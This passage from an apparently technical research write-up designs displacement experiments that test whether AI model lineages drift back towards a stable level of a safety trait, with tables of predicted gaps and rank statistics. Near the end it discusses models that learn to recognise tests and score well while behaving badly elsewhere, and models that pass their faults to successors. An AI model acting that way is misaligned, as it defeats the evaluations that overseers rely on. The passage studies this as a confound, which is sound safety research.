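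The harder items must measure the same trait as the easier ones. Developers often make a safety test harder by adding elaborate justifications or longer conversations, but models can have separate tendencies for these. A lineage might then level off on direct requests and keep improving on long conversations because developers shifted their attention from one to the other. The analyst can check for this by including easy and hard items of every type and repeating the comparison within each type. The analyst can also rate each item's difficulty using results from unrelated models, because if "hard" items are those the latest generation happened to fail, the next generation will do better on them by chance.

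### A displacement experiment

Researchers who only observe a lineage have to wait for it to move away from its usual level, and they cannot see what would have happened if it had not. In a displacement experiment, researchers push copies of one model to different trait levels and follow their descendants. Roe and colleagues did part of this by preparing seed models at several levels of a trait, but they measured the results with judge ratings on a bounded scale.

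A fuller design would start with one model and make three sets of copies. Researchers train one set to behave better than usual and one to behave worse, so that they end up 2 apart on the trait scale. The third set receives the same amount of training on neutral material, because training on any content can change a model. Researchers then start several lineages from each set, using different random seeds. They test every generation on a linked bank of items, including some that the best copies fail and some that the worst copies pass.

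The main result is the gap between the average traits of the high and low lineages, so any trend that affects both equally cancels out.

| Process | Gap after 1, 3 and 5 generations | Neutral copies |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | Spread out in no particular direction |
| Steady trend | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | Improve at a constant rate |
| Basin, retention of 0.8 | 1.6, 1.0, 0.7 | Stay near the fixed point or approach it |
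| Recipe that resets every copy | 0, 0, 0 | Stay at the level the recipe produces |
| Growing deviations, k = −0.2 | 2.4, 3.5, 5.0 | Move away from the balance point |

Random movement would make the measured gap vary around these predictions. With σ = 0.5 and ten lineages on each side, a random walk's gap after five generations would typically vary by 0.5 around 2. The basin's expected gap of 0.66 is 2.7 times that far below 2, so the experiment would usually tell them apart. Ten generations would separate them slightly less well, because the random variation would grow by a larger factor than the difference between the two expected gaps.

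A weak pull is much harder to detect. With a retention of 0.95, it would take about 56 lineages on each side to reach the same separation after ten generations. Experiments of that size are realistic only with small models, and their results may not carry over to larger ones.

Even this gap depends on the trait scale having equal units. Researchers can avoid that assumption by pairing every high lineage with every low one and calculating the share of pairs in which the high lineage's descendant still ranks above the low lineage's. That share is the same on any scale that preserves the ranking.

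| Generation | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 99.8% | 90% | 81% | 74% |
| Basin, retention of 0.8 | 98.8% | 72% | 57% | 51% |

The share falls towards 50% even for a random walk, because chance gradually reorders the lineages, so a decline alone is not evidence of a basin. The speed of the decline is more informative. After a probit transformation, a random walk's share falls to 32% of its first-generation value by generation 10, whatever the size of the steps or the initial push, while the basin's falls to 8%. The 32% figure assumes that the random steps are normally distributed with constant variance on some scale, but the researchers don't need to know which scale that is.

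### When a closing gap is not a basin

A shared training recipe can close the gap even if the models' own behavior contributes nothing. If every generation starts from the same original weights and learns mostly from the same data, high-scoring and low-scoring copies will have similar descendants. This reset can also be partial, in which case the gap shrinks gradually, as in the basin row, so the speed of the change is not enough to identify its cause.

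Researchers can test whether the training recipe or the models' own help closes the gap by changing which model helps. In half of the lineages, each model selects its successor's training data, grades the successor's answers and reviews the results. In the other half, one fixed model does this for every copy, and everything else stays the same. If the gap closes equally fast in both halves, the recipe is responsible. Christiano's hypothesis predicts that it closes faster when the displaced models do this work, at least for pushes that leave their preference for being corrected intact. If it closes more slowly, the displaced models are passing on their faults.

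Engineers can have the same effect as a recipe, because a team that sees a poor score will usually work harder on that lineage and pull it back towards the others. The people making repairs should therefore either not know which copy is which or follow a fixed procedure for all of them.

The push may be shallow. A few hundred training examples can change how a model answers familiar prompts while leaving most of its behaviour alone, and almost any further training may then undo the change. Pushing copies of the model by two different methods helps to reveal a shallow push. A second measure, such as an activation projection, also helps, because Vo and colleagues' models still had an internal trace of their owl preference under conditions where they never mentioned owls.

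Copies pushed towards worse behaviour might also learn to recognise tests. Their descendants could then close the gap in test scores while still behaving badly elsewhere. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be cautious, the estimated trait typically rose enough to close most of a gap of 2. Researchers should include items that resemble ordinary use and check whether the gap closes equally on those.

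Finally, the size of the push matters because a basin has edges. A lineage might recover from a push of 1 but be permanently changed by a push of 3. Or the basin might have a broad, flat floor and steep sides, so that small pushes go uncorrected while large ones are reversed. Testing several sizes in both directions would map the basin and show whether the mistakes developers make fall inside it.
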